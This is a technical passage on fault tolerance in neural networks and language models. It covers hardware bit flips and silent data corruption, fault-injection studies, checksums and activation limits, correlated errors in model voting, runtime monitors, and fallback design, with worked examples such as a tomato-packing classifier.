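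Random trials can miss the super weight even when they remove many weights at once. A trial that removes 1% of the weights has a 1% chance of including it, so ten trials would probably all miss it. Random trials are even less likely to include every neuron in a set that does damage only when all of them fail together. Qin and colleagues averaged ten random trials with up to 1,000 neurons turned off and saw only a gradual rise in perplexity. For a model with three critical neurons among 1.1 billion, the chance that 1,000 random ones include all three is less than 1 in 10¹⁸.

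A random test estimates the usual effect of a random fault, which is small for most weights. It does not measure the worst case, so a tester also has to search for critical parts, remove them one at a time and together, and report the worst result alongside the average.

### Using the bounds on a model with billions of weights

The worst-case bound explains what makes a network fragile, but its growth with depth alone would make it useless as a numerical estimate for a large language model. The formula also assumes a simple chain of layers with activations between 0 and 1, while language models have unbounded activations, skip connections and attention, which combines information from different tokens.

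The probabilistic bound gives usable numbers for wide, smooth networks, but it assumes that neighbouring parts do similar work, and a super weight breaks that assumption. Its fault model also comes from neuromorphic chips, where each neuron is a physical component that can fail independently. On a GPU, a fault is more likely to corrupt a stored number or a circuit used for many neurons in turn. At a crash probability of 1 in 10,000, a model with 1.1 billion neurons would have about 110,000 off at once, far more than Qin and colleagues tried.

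An engineer can learn more by searching directly for critical weights. If the search finds a handful, the engineer can store spare copies of them and compare the copies regularly, which takes almost no extra memory or computation. The list should still be valid after fine-tuning, since Yu, Su and Qin, with their respective colleagues, all found the critical parts in the same places afterwards. It won't apply to a model trained again from scratch. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of the model Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds. The three positions with the largest activations were different in every version, although in each they settled early in training.

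Developers may also be able to train models without such extremes. McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, limits how large the activations grow. They also cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained without the usual outliers by changing the training algorithm. These results don't establish whether such a model would still work after losing any one weight, and removing the outliers could make a model more vulnerable to adversarial inputs. When Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest activations of their small GPT to zero, the share of its predictions that withstood slight adversarial changes to the input fell from 59% to 2%.

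## Bit flips in weights and activations

A defective circuit or a stray particle in a chip changes one number into another, and the program keeps running with the wrong value. If the hardware doesn't report the error, engineers call this silent data corruption. Setting a neuron or a weight to zero is an easy way to test a network, but chips usually don't fail that way.

### How often chips corrupt data

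In a soft error, a high-energy particle flips a bit on a healthy chip, and the next computation is correct. Other corruption comes from a lasting defect in the silicon. Meta (2025) estimates that soft errors used to affect about one device in a million in its data centres, whereas silent corruption now affects about one in a thousand. It attributes the increase to the denser circuits of AI chips, but gives no time period for either figure.

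*LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that the six were only 1.4% of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions. But that count leaves out corruption that didn't stop the job or that nobody traced.

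*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks computations during training at ByteDance. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure. The rate was one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs.

All 18 incidents came from lasting defects, but such defects don't cause errors in every run. The researchers ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU with identical settings, and only one run went wrong.

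Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs, also from ByteDance. A quarter had failed tests before deployment, but 40% started corrupting data only after about a year of use, which suggests wear. Some GPUs gave wrong results only for certain operations, number formats or input ranges, which helps explain why standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts looked normal.

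During training, GPUs exchange the gradients used to update the weights, so one GPU's error can reach all the others. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults while training models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Some faults caused a brief spike in the loss, some left lasting differences in the weights, and some spread NaN ("not a number"), which marks an undefined result. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) studied real defects, using machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, and found that wrong values were generally rare but sometimes off by large factors.

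Engineers often mistake such errors for software bugs. In one case that Zheng and colleagues describe, a corrupted token count crashed the program several lines later, in correct code. In another, a team ran the same training job ten times from the same saved state. The loss spiked in six runs, at different steps, whereas a software bug would usually cause a spike at the same step each time.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

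The damage depends on which bit flips. Many language models store numbers in a 16-bit format called float16, which has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. For ordinary values, the stored number is

(−1)^S × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

where S, E and F are the sign, exponent and fraction bits read as whole numbers. For 0.5, S is 0, E is 14 and F is 0. Counting from 0 at the right, the top exponent bit is bit 14.

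| Flipped bit | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 01110 | 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| 15 (sign) | 1 | 01110 | 0000000000 | −0.5 |
| 14 (top exponent bit) | 0 | 11110 | 0000000000 | 32,768 |
| 10 (lowest exponent bit) | 0 | 01111 | 0000000000 | 1 |
| 0 (lowest fraction bit) | 0 | 01110 | 0000000001 | about 0.5005 |

Flipping bit 14 raises E from 14 to 30, which multiplies the value by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. This bit is 0 in every number with magnitude below 2, including nearly all weights. In numbers with magnitude 2 or more, the bit is 1, so flipping it makes the magnitude much smaller.

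The bfloat16 (BF16) format has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

### Injecting faults on purpose

Because real corruption is rare and erratic, researchers usually imitate it:

1. Run the model on an input without a fault and save the output.
2. Choose a location (such as one weight or activation), a moment in the computation and a bit.
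3. Run the model on the same input again and flip that bit at that moment.
4. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with other locations, moments, bits and inputs.

An early tool for this was TensorFI, which Chen, Narayanan and colleagues (2020) built for models written with Google's TensorFlow library. TensorFlow represents a model as a graph of operations, such as additions and multiplications. TensorFI makes a copy of the graph in which any operation can return a corrupted result. The user can flip one bit, replace a value with a random one or set a whole output to zero, and can limit each run to a single fault. TensorFI assumes that faults occur only while a trained model is running and that its stored weights are correct.

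### The LLMFI study

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) introduces LLMFI, a similar tool for language models. It can imitate a circuit fault by flipping a bit in an activation just after the model computes it, or a memory fault by flipping a bit in a weight, which then stays wrong for the rest of the answer.

The tests covered three models from 2023 and 2024 (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B) on thirteen tasks. Nine tasks were multiple-choice, including two multilingual ones, and the other four were mathematics or coding problems. Each run had one bit flip in a random part of the model, with ten runs per input. The models used float16 and always picked the highest-scoring token, so any change in the output came from the flip.

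LLMFI distinguishes a first-token stage from prefill and decoding. In this stage, the model processes the last token of the prompt and produces the first token of the answer. The table shows average accuracy across the three models for the two tasks where accuracy fell most.

| Task | Accuracy without a fault | Stage of the fault | Flip in an activation | Flip in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 83.71% | Prefill | 82.81% | 82.05% |
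| | | First token | 79.47% | 83.12% |
| | | Decoding | 83.71% | 83.71% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 42.43% | Prefill | 40.18% | 38.23% |
| | | First token | 38.48% | 37.43% |
| | | Decoding | 41.99% | 41.85% |

Huang and colleagues report largest average drops of 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 on generative ones. (The rounded figures in the table give 4.24 and 5.00.) Individual models sometimes lost slightly more. For example, Gemma's accuracy on HumanEval fell 5.31 points, from 32.22% to 26.91%.

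Recovery also depended on the number format. Models recovered best from flips in integer formats, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Float32 and bfloat16 both have eight exponent bits, but a random flip is twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit in bfloat16 because it has 16 bits in total instead of 32. That may explain why bfloat16 did worse.

### Where the models are weakest

The first-token stage is a weak point. In a multiple-choice test, the first token is usually the answer, so a flip during decoding comes too late to change it. In a longer answer, every later token builds on the first. Faults at a few later steps can also affect accuracy. When Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth decoding step of one mathematics problem, accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps but fell by up to 10% at two of them. They suggest that such steps produce tokens like the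 numbers in a calculation.

Flips in activations also did more damage in the last three or four of a model's blocks, each of which contains an attention layer and a feed-forward part. Phi's accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, was between 81.26% and 82.21% with faults in any of its first 29 blocks, and between 80.16% and 80.39% with faults in the last three. One possible explanation for this small gap is that an error near the end passes through fewer layers that could dampen it.

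Within the last block, the down projection was the weakest part. Flips there lowered BoolQ accuracy to 76.78% for Phi, 72.13% for DeepSeek and 74.58% for Gemma, 7 to 10 points below their normal scores. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the layer's shape. The down projection turns a long list of numbers into a shorter one, which concentrates an error, whereas the layer before it makes the list longer and spreads the error out. The down projection's position may also matter, because it is the last step in the block and almost nothing after it could correct its output.

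### Flipping bits in GPU instructions

LLMFI can corrupt only weights, activations and the key-value cache, but a GPU also computes with memory addresses and counters. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in registers, which hold the numbers each instruction uses. They tested six models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion weights.

With one flip, 21.7% of runs either crashed or produced at least one different token. With eight flips, 85.6% did, close to the 85.9% expected if each flip acted independently (1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸).

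Crashes were common because a wrong address often points to memory that the program isn't allowed to access. When a flip hit one of the low-order bits, about 17% of runs crashed, but fewer than 1% finished with a wrong output (a silent error). The exception was bit 30, the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number, where silent errors reached 23.4% in the GPT-2 models and 24.2% in the Llama 3.2 models. In one run, flipping this bit changed a value from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷. The results of both studies suggest that the top exponent bit is the main source of silent errors. However, a study that flips only weights and activations misses most of the crashes.

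The studies agree less about which layers are most vulnerable. Chai and colleagues found that the output layer, which turns the last block's result into token scores, was the most vulnerable component in every model. That fits LLMFI's finding that errors near the end do more harm. But they also found weak spots near the start, such as the first layer of the 3-billion-weight Llama. Some of these may be due to chance, since 5,000 flips over 28 layers is fewer than 180 per layer, and the calculation used only flips that changed a layer's output. The studies also used different models and test inputs, so engineers should measure their own model instead of assuming that only the last blocks need protection.

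### What average accuracy hides

An average loss of 4 or 5 points combines many harmless flips with a few disastrous ones. When Huang and colleagues flipped only bit 14 during prefill, Phi's accuracy on BoolQ fell 21.21 points, from 84.00% to 62.79%. Flipping any other bit left accuracy above 80%. A random flip hits bit 14 one time in 16, so that bit contributes 21.21 / 16 = 1.33 points to the average loss. Random flips during prefill lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average, so bit 14 probably accounts for nearly all of that loss.

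Averaging over locations also hides large drops in accuracy. Bit flips in the key-value cache lowered Phi's accuracy on ARC by only 0.78 points on average, but flips in layer 9's part of the cache lowered it by almost 12.

Accuracy also doesn't show how many answers a fault ruined, because a model that guesses at random still gets about half of all yes/no questions right. A fall from 83.71% to 79.47% means that about 13% of runs went wrong if harmful flips make the model guess, but only about 5% if they make it write gibberish. Chai and colleagues' measure can overstate the damage, because it counts any changed token as an error, even a harmless synonym. A more useful report would give the results for each bit and location, with examples of the wrong outputs.

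Both studies also assume random, one-off flips, whereas the defects at ByteDance kept recurring on the same GPUs. Lei and colleagues traced one defect to a single matrix unit, which produced wrong numbers mostly in groups of four, at regular intervals across the output. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, which simulates faults in a GPU's logic gates, describes errors that affect several bits and cluster among threads running together. In LLMFI's tests of Phi, two flips in one weight did more harm than one, lowering average accuracy over the thirteen tasks from 65.5% to 61.9%, compared with 64.0% for a single flip.

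### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data, commonly 8 for every 64 bits of data. If one bit flips, the hardware uses the check bits to find it and flip it back. If two flip, the hardware can report the error but can't repair the data. Recent GPUs then replace the faulty row of memory with a spare.

This works well for stored data. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two and a half years of logs from a cluster with 1,168 GPUs. The average time between memory errors was more than 30 times as long as between errors in other GPU hardware. The logs contain only errors that the hardware noticed and could not simply correct, so they exclude silent corruption.

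Error-correcting memory can't detect errors made before a number reaches it. If a faulty circuit multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 7, the memory stores 7 with valid check bits. It can also miss errors that occur in memory. AEGIS caught a one-bit change in a stored number that had set off no alarm, but Zheng and colleagues traced none of their cases to memory.

### Checksums on matrix products

Matrix multiplication makes up most of a language model's work, and a program can check it without repeating it. Suppose a GPU multiplies two small matrices:

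A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 50]

(A semicolon separates the rows.) The program adds up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplies A by these sums:

1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41
3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

These should equal the row sums of AB, and they do: 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93. Suppose a flipped bit turns 50 into 58. The second row then adds up to 101 instead of 93, so it contains an error. A similar check on the columns gives 80 instead of 72 for the second column. The wrong number must be where that row and column meet, and subtracting the excess of 8 restores it.

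Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps and checking the result takes about n², so the check becomes a smaller share of the work as the matrices grow. However, the check misses an input that was already wrong, because both calculations use the same wrong number.

Rounding makes the check harder because the two sums never match exactly in 16-bit arithmetic, and a tolerance wide enough for ordinary rounding can hide real errors. AEGIS avoids most of this problem by computing the checksum from the 32-bit totals that GPUs keep internally before rounding the result to 16 bits. In tests with injected errors, checksums computed from the rounded results worked about as well only when the errors were roughly 10,000 times larger. If a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats the calculation during idle time and reports a fault only if the results differ.

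Training often computes the same activations twice to save memory, and AEGIS also compares the two results. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents, though checksums ran on only a sample of operations. The whole system slowed training by 0.86%, or by up to 2.6% in tests with every checksum on. It missed at least one faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not check.

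For inference, Huang and colleagues propose checking only layers whose output is the same length as their input or shorter, such as the down projection. These layers account for 31% to 32% of the matrix computation, and protecting them prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss. They estimated the overhead by counting arithmetic operations, so the actual slowdown could be larger if the checks also increase memory traffic.

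### Limits on activation range

The most harmful flips produce enormous numbers, so a program can record each layer's largest activation during normal runs and cap later activations at that value. In a 16-bit 0.5, only flipping the top exponent bit gives a value above 1. That flip gives 32,768, which the program would replace with 12 if the layer's recorded maximum were 12, so the cap stops the worst case. The check needs only one comparison per activation.

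Limits on activations are less suitable for language models, which rely on a few huge activations. A limit low enough to catch most faults might also cut those off, and Fahradyan and colleagues found that removing just four of them badly damaged a small GPT. Separate limits for each neuron would help. Meta describes a method that records the usual output range of every neuron, but says it has high overhead and suggests applying it to a sample of the computations.

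Limits also miss small errors. One of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied gave results that were off by less than 0.001. They also tested a method that sets limits on values used to update the weights during training. It slowed training by only 1% but caught half of the real defective GPUs and a third of injected faults, on average 25 training steps late.

Another way to prevent enormous numbers is to use 8-bit whole numbers, which have no exponent. Huang and colleagues did this for Phi's down projections. ARC accuracy with a fault rose from 81.76% to 83.01%, but accuracy without one fell from 85.20% to 84.39%. The change would improve overall accuracy only if faults affected more than 39% of requests. When faults are as rare as those at ByteDance, it makes sense only for developers who already want 8-bit numbers for speed or to save memory.

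### Repeating a computation

Since the first token matters so much, Huang and colleagues also propose computing it twice. The second pass reuses the key-value cache and processes only the prompt's last token. If the two tokens differ, the program discards the answer and starts again. This check caught 82.2% of the faults that lowered accuracy, and it increased the wait for the first token by 3.37%.

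Comparing the tokens from two passes mostly misses errors in the cache, which both passes read, and it does not protect later tokens. It works only if a healthy model picks the same token twice, so it doesn't suit software that picks tokens at random. A defective GPU may also make the same mistake both times.

Altenbernd and colleagues apply the same idea to training. When an update to the weights looks suspicious, their method recomputes the latest step. This effectively limited the damage in their experiments, but somebody still has to find and remove any GPU with a lasting defect.

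Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, does this by splitting the cluster into two halves after a suspicious event. Both halves repeat the same steps on the same data, and a mismatch shows which group of machines contains the faulty GPU. This requires healthy GPUs to produce bit-identical results, so the engineers fixed the order of every addition and message. That had almost no effect on training speed, and SDCHunter itself added less than 4% overhead. It has found 40 defective GPUs. Training usually resumes within an hour without the suspect machines, while engineers repeat the failing computation on those machines to find the faulty GPU.

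## Redundant models, monitors and fallback

Repeating a computation can expose a defective GPU, but not a badly trained model, which gives the same wrong answer every time on a healthy GPU. To tolerate such a model's errors, a system has to detect and contain them before anything acts on the wrong output, then get the answer from a substitute or stop.

A fail-safe design, which stops the system after a failure, is enough where stopping is harmless. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a railway system around Gothenburg that runs two separately written programs and turns the signals red if their results differ. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so it needs a fail-operational design, which keeps delivering the service after a failure. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps. This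 control system is fail-safe because it disconnects after a set delay if the programs' outputs differ by more than a threshold. The aircraft as a whole is fail-operational because backup procedures still allow a safe flight and landing.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) gives the usual rule for how many redundant components a design needs. A system with two can detect a disagreement and switch to a safe state, but it needs three to outvote the faulty one and keep running.

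### Two votes out of three

Suppose the packing plant trains three classifiers, each of which mislabels 1% of tomatoes, and uses the majority label. With only two possible labels, the majority is wrong whenever at least two classifiers are. If each fails independently with probability p, the chance of that is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers the three ways exactly two can fail, and p³ is the chance that all three do. With p = 0.01, the result is 0.000298, or about 0.03%.

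Now suppose that a tenth of each classifier's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as wrong labels in a shared training set. Engineers call this common-cause failure. All three then fail together on 0.1% of tomatoes, and each fails separately on another 0.9%:

0.001 + 3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.00124

The vote is now wrong on about 0.12% of tomatoes. That is still only an eighth of one classifier's error rate, but it is four times what the rate would be if the classifiers failed independently. Shared failures account for about four fifths of the 0.12%, and adding more classifiers can't reduce them.

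The plant could also use two classifiers and call a person whenever they disagree. Both would be wrong on about 0.11% of tomatoes, slightly fewer than the vote gets wrong, but a person would have to look at 1.8% of the crop. The third classifier therefore reduces how often a person is called but doesn't reduce wrong labels.

### Separately written programs

N-version programming applies the same idea to ordinary software. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference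 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Each common fault the researchers analysed involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching doesn't explain the overlap.

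Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they explicitly did not conclude that it never works. Some proponents of the method attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents had written from the same specification. The result was similar, with 429 coincident failures against an expected 115. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

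More than half of that 387 came from one program that failed 10,469 times, which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. Voting helped much less with the most common mistake, computing the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle enclosing them. About 32% of the groups still failed. These groups failed 416 tests on average and at most 419, so most of them probably failed the same tests.

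Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, in which twelve language models attempted 224 programming problems. Voting among three solutions achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, or 27% if all three came from one model. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, where a backup would be most useful.

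### Language models that fail together

Developers also let language models vote on answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often when both were wrong.

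A common way to express the loss is as a number of independent votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. In an example from *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), eight runs of one model with a ρ of 0.3 count as only 2.6 votes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a ρ of 0.56 for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when the models picked the better of two responses. The three models were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes, even though they come from different companies. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

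In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another or which explanation fits a story. Together, the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. On one of the sets, all nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions in that study, at least one model was right.

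| Questions | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison slightly favors the best model over the vote, because the researchers identified that model after seeing the answers. Kohli also deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of the "wrong" answers are debatable. However, the panel was also worth only two votes on a different kind of task, where it was 93% accurate.

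Making models more independent does not necessarily make their majority vote more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues pooled six leading models with five small open ones, the panel was worth 3.8 votes instead of 1.4, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models above. Developers who want diversity should choose it with particular faults in mind. Delseny and colleagues list five things that can differ between redundant models: training data, type of model, software framework, sensors and hardware. For example, a second camera protects the packing plant against a fogged lens, but not against mislabelled striped tomatoes.

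If wrongly accepting something is far worse than wrongly rejecting it, the voter can require more than a majority to accept it. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates the threshold from how bad each kind of error is and how much the models' failures overlap.

### Withholding doubtful answers

A monitor is a component that checks another component while it runs, and raises an alarm or withholds an output. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish monitors by what they detect:

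- An operating-domain monitor detects conditions for which nobody designed the system. At the plant, this could be a simple input check on the brightness and size of each photograph.
- An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that differ from the training data, for instance because their activations lie far from those of the training photographs.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that this particular model is about to be wrong.

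People often use out-of-distribution detectors to predict wrong outputs, but Dario and colleagues call unfamiliarity a rough proxy for error at best. A classifier may label an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one incorrectly.

The simplest monitor is a confidence threshold. The plant accepts a label only if the classifier's score for it is high enough, and otherwise the classifier abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold should lower both. For the classifier that got 100 of 10,000 photographs wrong, the trade might look like this:

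| Minimum score | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100 | 100% | 1.00% |
| 0.80 | 9,600 | 48 | 96% | 0.50% |
| 0.95 | 8,800 | 22 | 88% | 0.25% |

At the strictest setting, the plant avoids 78 wrong labels but gives up 1,122 right ones. Rejecting labels with low scores helps only if wrong labels tend to get low scores. A classifier that learned from mislabelled striped tomatoes may give them wrong labels with high scores. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small sample, where most of the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 shared with Claude models came with high confidence from both. Neither a threshold nor a vote would have caught those answers.

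### How much monitors catch

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built a monitor for a network that detects road users in data from a car's laser scanner. The monitor uses the network's activations over four successive frames to predict whether the network has missed a road user in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead. The researchers tested it on 6,019 frames, of which 918 contained a miss. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they reported.

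| Frames with a miss that it caught | False-alarm rate | Misses caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 459 | 1,219 |
| 80% | 50.2% | 734 | 2,561 |
| 90% | 64.2% | 826 | 3,275 |
| 95% | 75.9% | 872 | 3,872 |

At any of these settings, the monitor raises too many alarms for a car to brake at every one. Yatbaz and colleagues present it as one warning signal among others, and one that takes little compute. The detector's own confidence was worse than guessing at identifying frames with a miss, with an AUC of 0.436. They suggest that these frames tend to contain more objects, which makes a high top score more likely. A missed pedestrian may also have no score at all.

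Monitors detect lasting changes more reliably than single unusual inputs. *TERMon* (2026) describes an input monitor that flagged only 13.6% of images from an unfamiliar data set, too few to protect any single decision, with a false-alarm rate of 1.03%. But if the camera feed changed permanently to such images, an alarm set to go off at six or more flags per 100 images would detect the change in over 99% of batches. It would go off in fewer than one normal batch in 1,000. Both figures assume that the flags are independent. Detection also depends on the kind of change. A threshold on one feature caught 82.4% of images with altered contrast, but the monitor did not reliably detect noise or blur.

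A monitor needs a longer window to detect a slow change than a sudden one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) contrasts a lighting failure in a warehouse with the gradual growth of plants around a farm robot.

### Testing the monitor as a unit

A monitor can itself fail, either by missing the main model's failures or by raising false alarms. To count these errors, a tester needs labels that record whether the main model failed on each input, rather than whether the input was unusual. The test data should also come from separate occasions, because neighbouring frames from one drive look alike. Yatbaz and colleagues used 560 driving scenes for training, 140 for choosing settings and 150 for the final test.

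The tester should fix the alarm threshold before the test. The table above uses thresholds chosen from the test frames, so a real car might not achieve the same trade-off. With the threshold fixed at 0.5 in advance, the monitor caught an average of 66% of the frames with a miss, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across three training runs.

Testers can also inject faults into the monitor, by freezing it at "no alarm", delaying its output or cutting off its input, and check whether the rest of the system detects the fault. Faults that could disable the model and its monitor together are also worth injecting. If both use the same fogged camera, testing them separately will overstate how well they work as a pair.

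### An ensemble that misread its own failures

In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested the failure handling of a system they had already deployed to estimate whether an image is AI-generated. Three detectors produce five scores between 0 ("real") and 1 ("AI-generated"). Three of the scores come from differently trained copies of one detector, AIDE. A fusion model of 100 small decision trees combines the scores into one probability.

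In an early version of the system, a detector that couldn't read an image returned 0, which the system treated as high confidence that the image was real. The team changed this so that a failed detector returned a "missing" marker, and chose a type of decision tree in which each branch has a default direction for missing values. The system also attached a warning to any verdict based on incomplete scores.

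On Apple computers, a fault in the PyTorch library made the AIDE detector return NaN for every image. The system computed its verdict from the other two detectors but presented it as the consensus of all five scores. One document received a probability of 100% on one run and 2% on another. The team now runs a fixed dummy input through AIDE at start-up and moves the detector to the CPU if the result isn't a finite number.

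Ordinary testing revealed nothing about how the system handled missing scores, because no detector abstained on any of the 2,080 test images. Singh and colleagues therefore constructed 14 inputs to provoke failures, including unusual colour formats, damaged files, an empty file and images of extreme shape. Three unreadable files made every detector fail, and the system correctly reported an error instead of a verdict. Two inputs made only some of the detectors fail:

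| Input | Missing scores | Remaining scores | System's probability of "AI-generated" | With the quorum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 pixel | 4 of 5 | 0.019 | 99.85% | No verdict |
| 4096 × 3 pixels | 3 of 5 | 0.282 and 0.225 | 99.91% | 25.35% |

In both cases, every working detector leaned towards "real", but the system assigned the opposite answer a probability close to 1. The warning did appear next to that probability.

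The default directions caused this. The fusion model's training data had no missing scores, so training never set those directions to anything meaningful, and nearly all of them happened to lead towards "AI-generated". When Singh and colleagues gave the model only five missing scores, it returned 99.95%. With so many branches following their defaults, one or two real scores could not change the result.

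The three AIDE scores disappeared together because all three copies select small patches of the image in the same way, and that step fails on images with extreme shapes. Tests that delete scores independently at random rarely reproduce this. In one such test, on a fusion model retrained for the face images, deleting half the scores lowered accuracy from 98.05% to 73.3%. That drop is serious, but it does not reveal the near-certain verdicts that contradict all the evidence.

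As a remedy, Singh and colleagues propose a quorum rule outside the trained model. The system gives a verdict only if at least two types of detector have returned a score, and it then averages the available scores. The single pixel gets no verdict, because only one type of detector returned a score. The long sliver gets 25.35%, in line with both available scores. The rule needs no retraining, and anyone can read it and predict what it will do. Training the fusion model on examples with missing scores would also help, but only for the combinations of failures that someone had thought to include.

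Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one codebase and constructed both inputs that triggered the problem, so the study doesn't show how often it would occur in use. They also tested the quorum rule only on the two cases that had prompted it. The rule counts types of detector regardless of quality, and one of the two detectors remaining for the sliver was barely better than guessing on the face images (an AUC of 0.62). The right answer for a single pixel is also unclear. A minimum height and width for uploaded images would have stopped both inputs before they reached a detector.

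### What takes over

When a monitor or quorum rule withholds an answer, the system needs a fallback. In the simplex architecture, which Delseny and colleagues describe for neural controllers, a decision block switches to a simpler controller that performs less well but can be verified thoroughly. A good substitute may not exist, however, because people tend to use machine learning where no conventional method works as well.

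How good the substitute has to be is a matter of arithmetic. If c is the coverage, r the error rate on answered inputs and s the substitute's error rate on the rest, the whole system's error rate is

c × r + (1 − c) × s

With the strictest threshold at the packing plant, the total error rate is 0.88 × 0.25% + 0.12 × s. If a person takes over and mislabels 2% of the withheld tomatoes, the total is 0.46%, less than half the original 1%. If a simple colour rule takes over and mislabels 10%, the total is 1.42%, and the plant would make fewer errors without the monitor. The break-even point is 6.5%, which is the classifier's error rate on the withheld photographs. Those photographs are harder than average, so a substitute's accuracy on ordinary tomatoes is a poor guide to its accuracy on them.

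The substitute also needs enough capacity. On a normal day it handles 12% of the tomatoes, but if a lens fogs up, the classifier may withhold a decision on nearly all of them. The plant then needs enough people to sort them, or it has to stop the line.

The switching code can contain faults too, like the missing rule in Sentry's European deployment. The packing plant can look for such faults by switching the classifier off for an hour during a normal shift and checking that the tomatoes still end up in the right place.

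## Faults that pass between components in pipelines and agents

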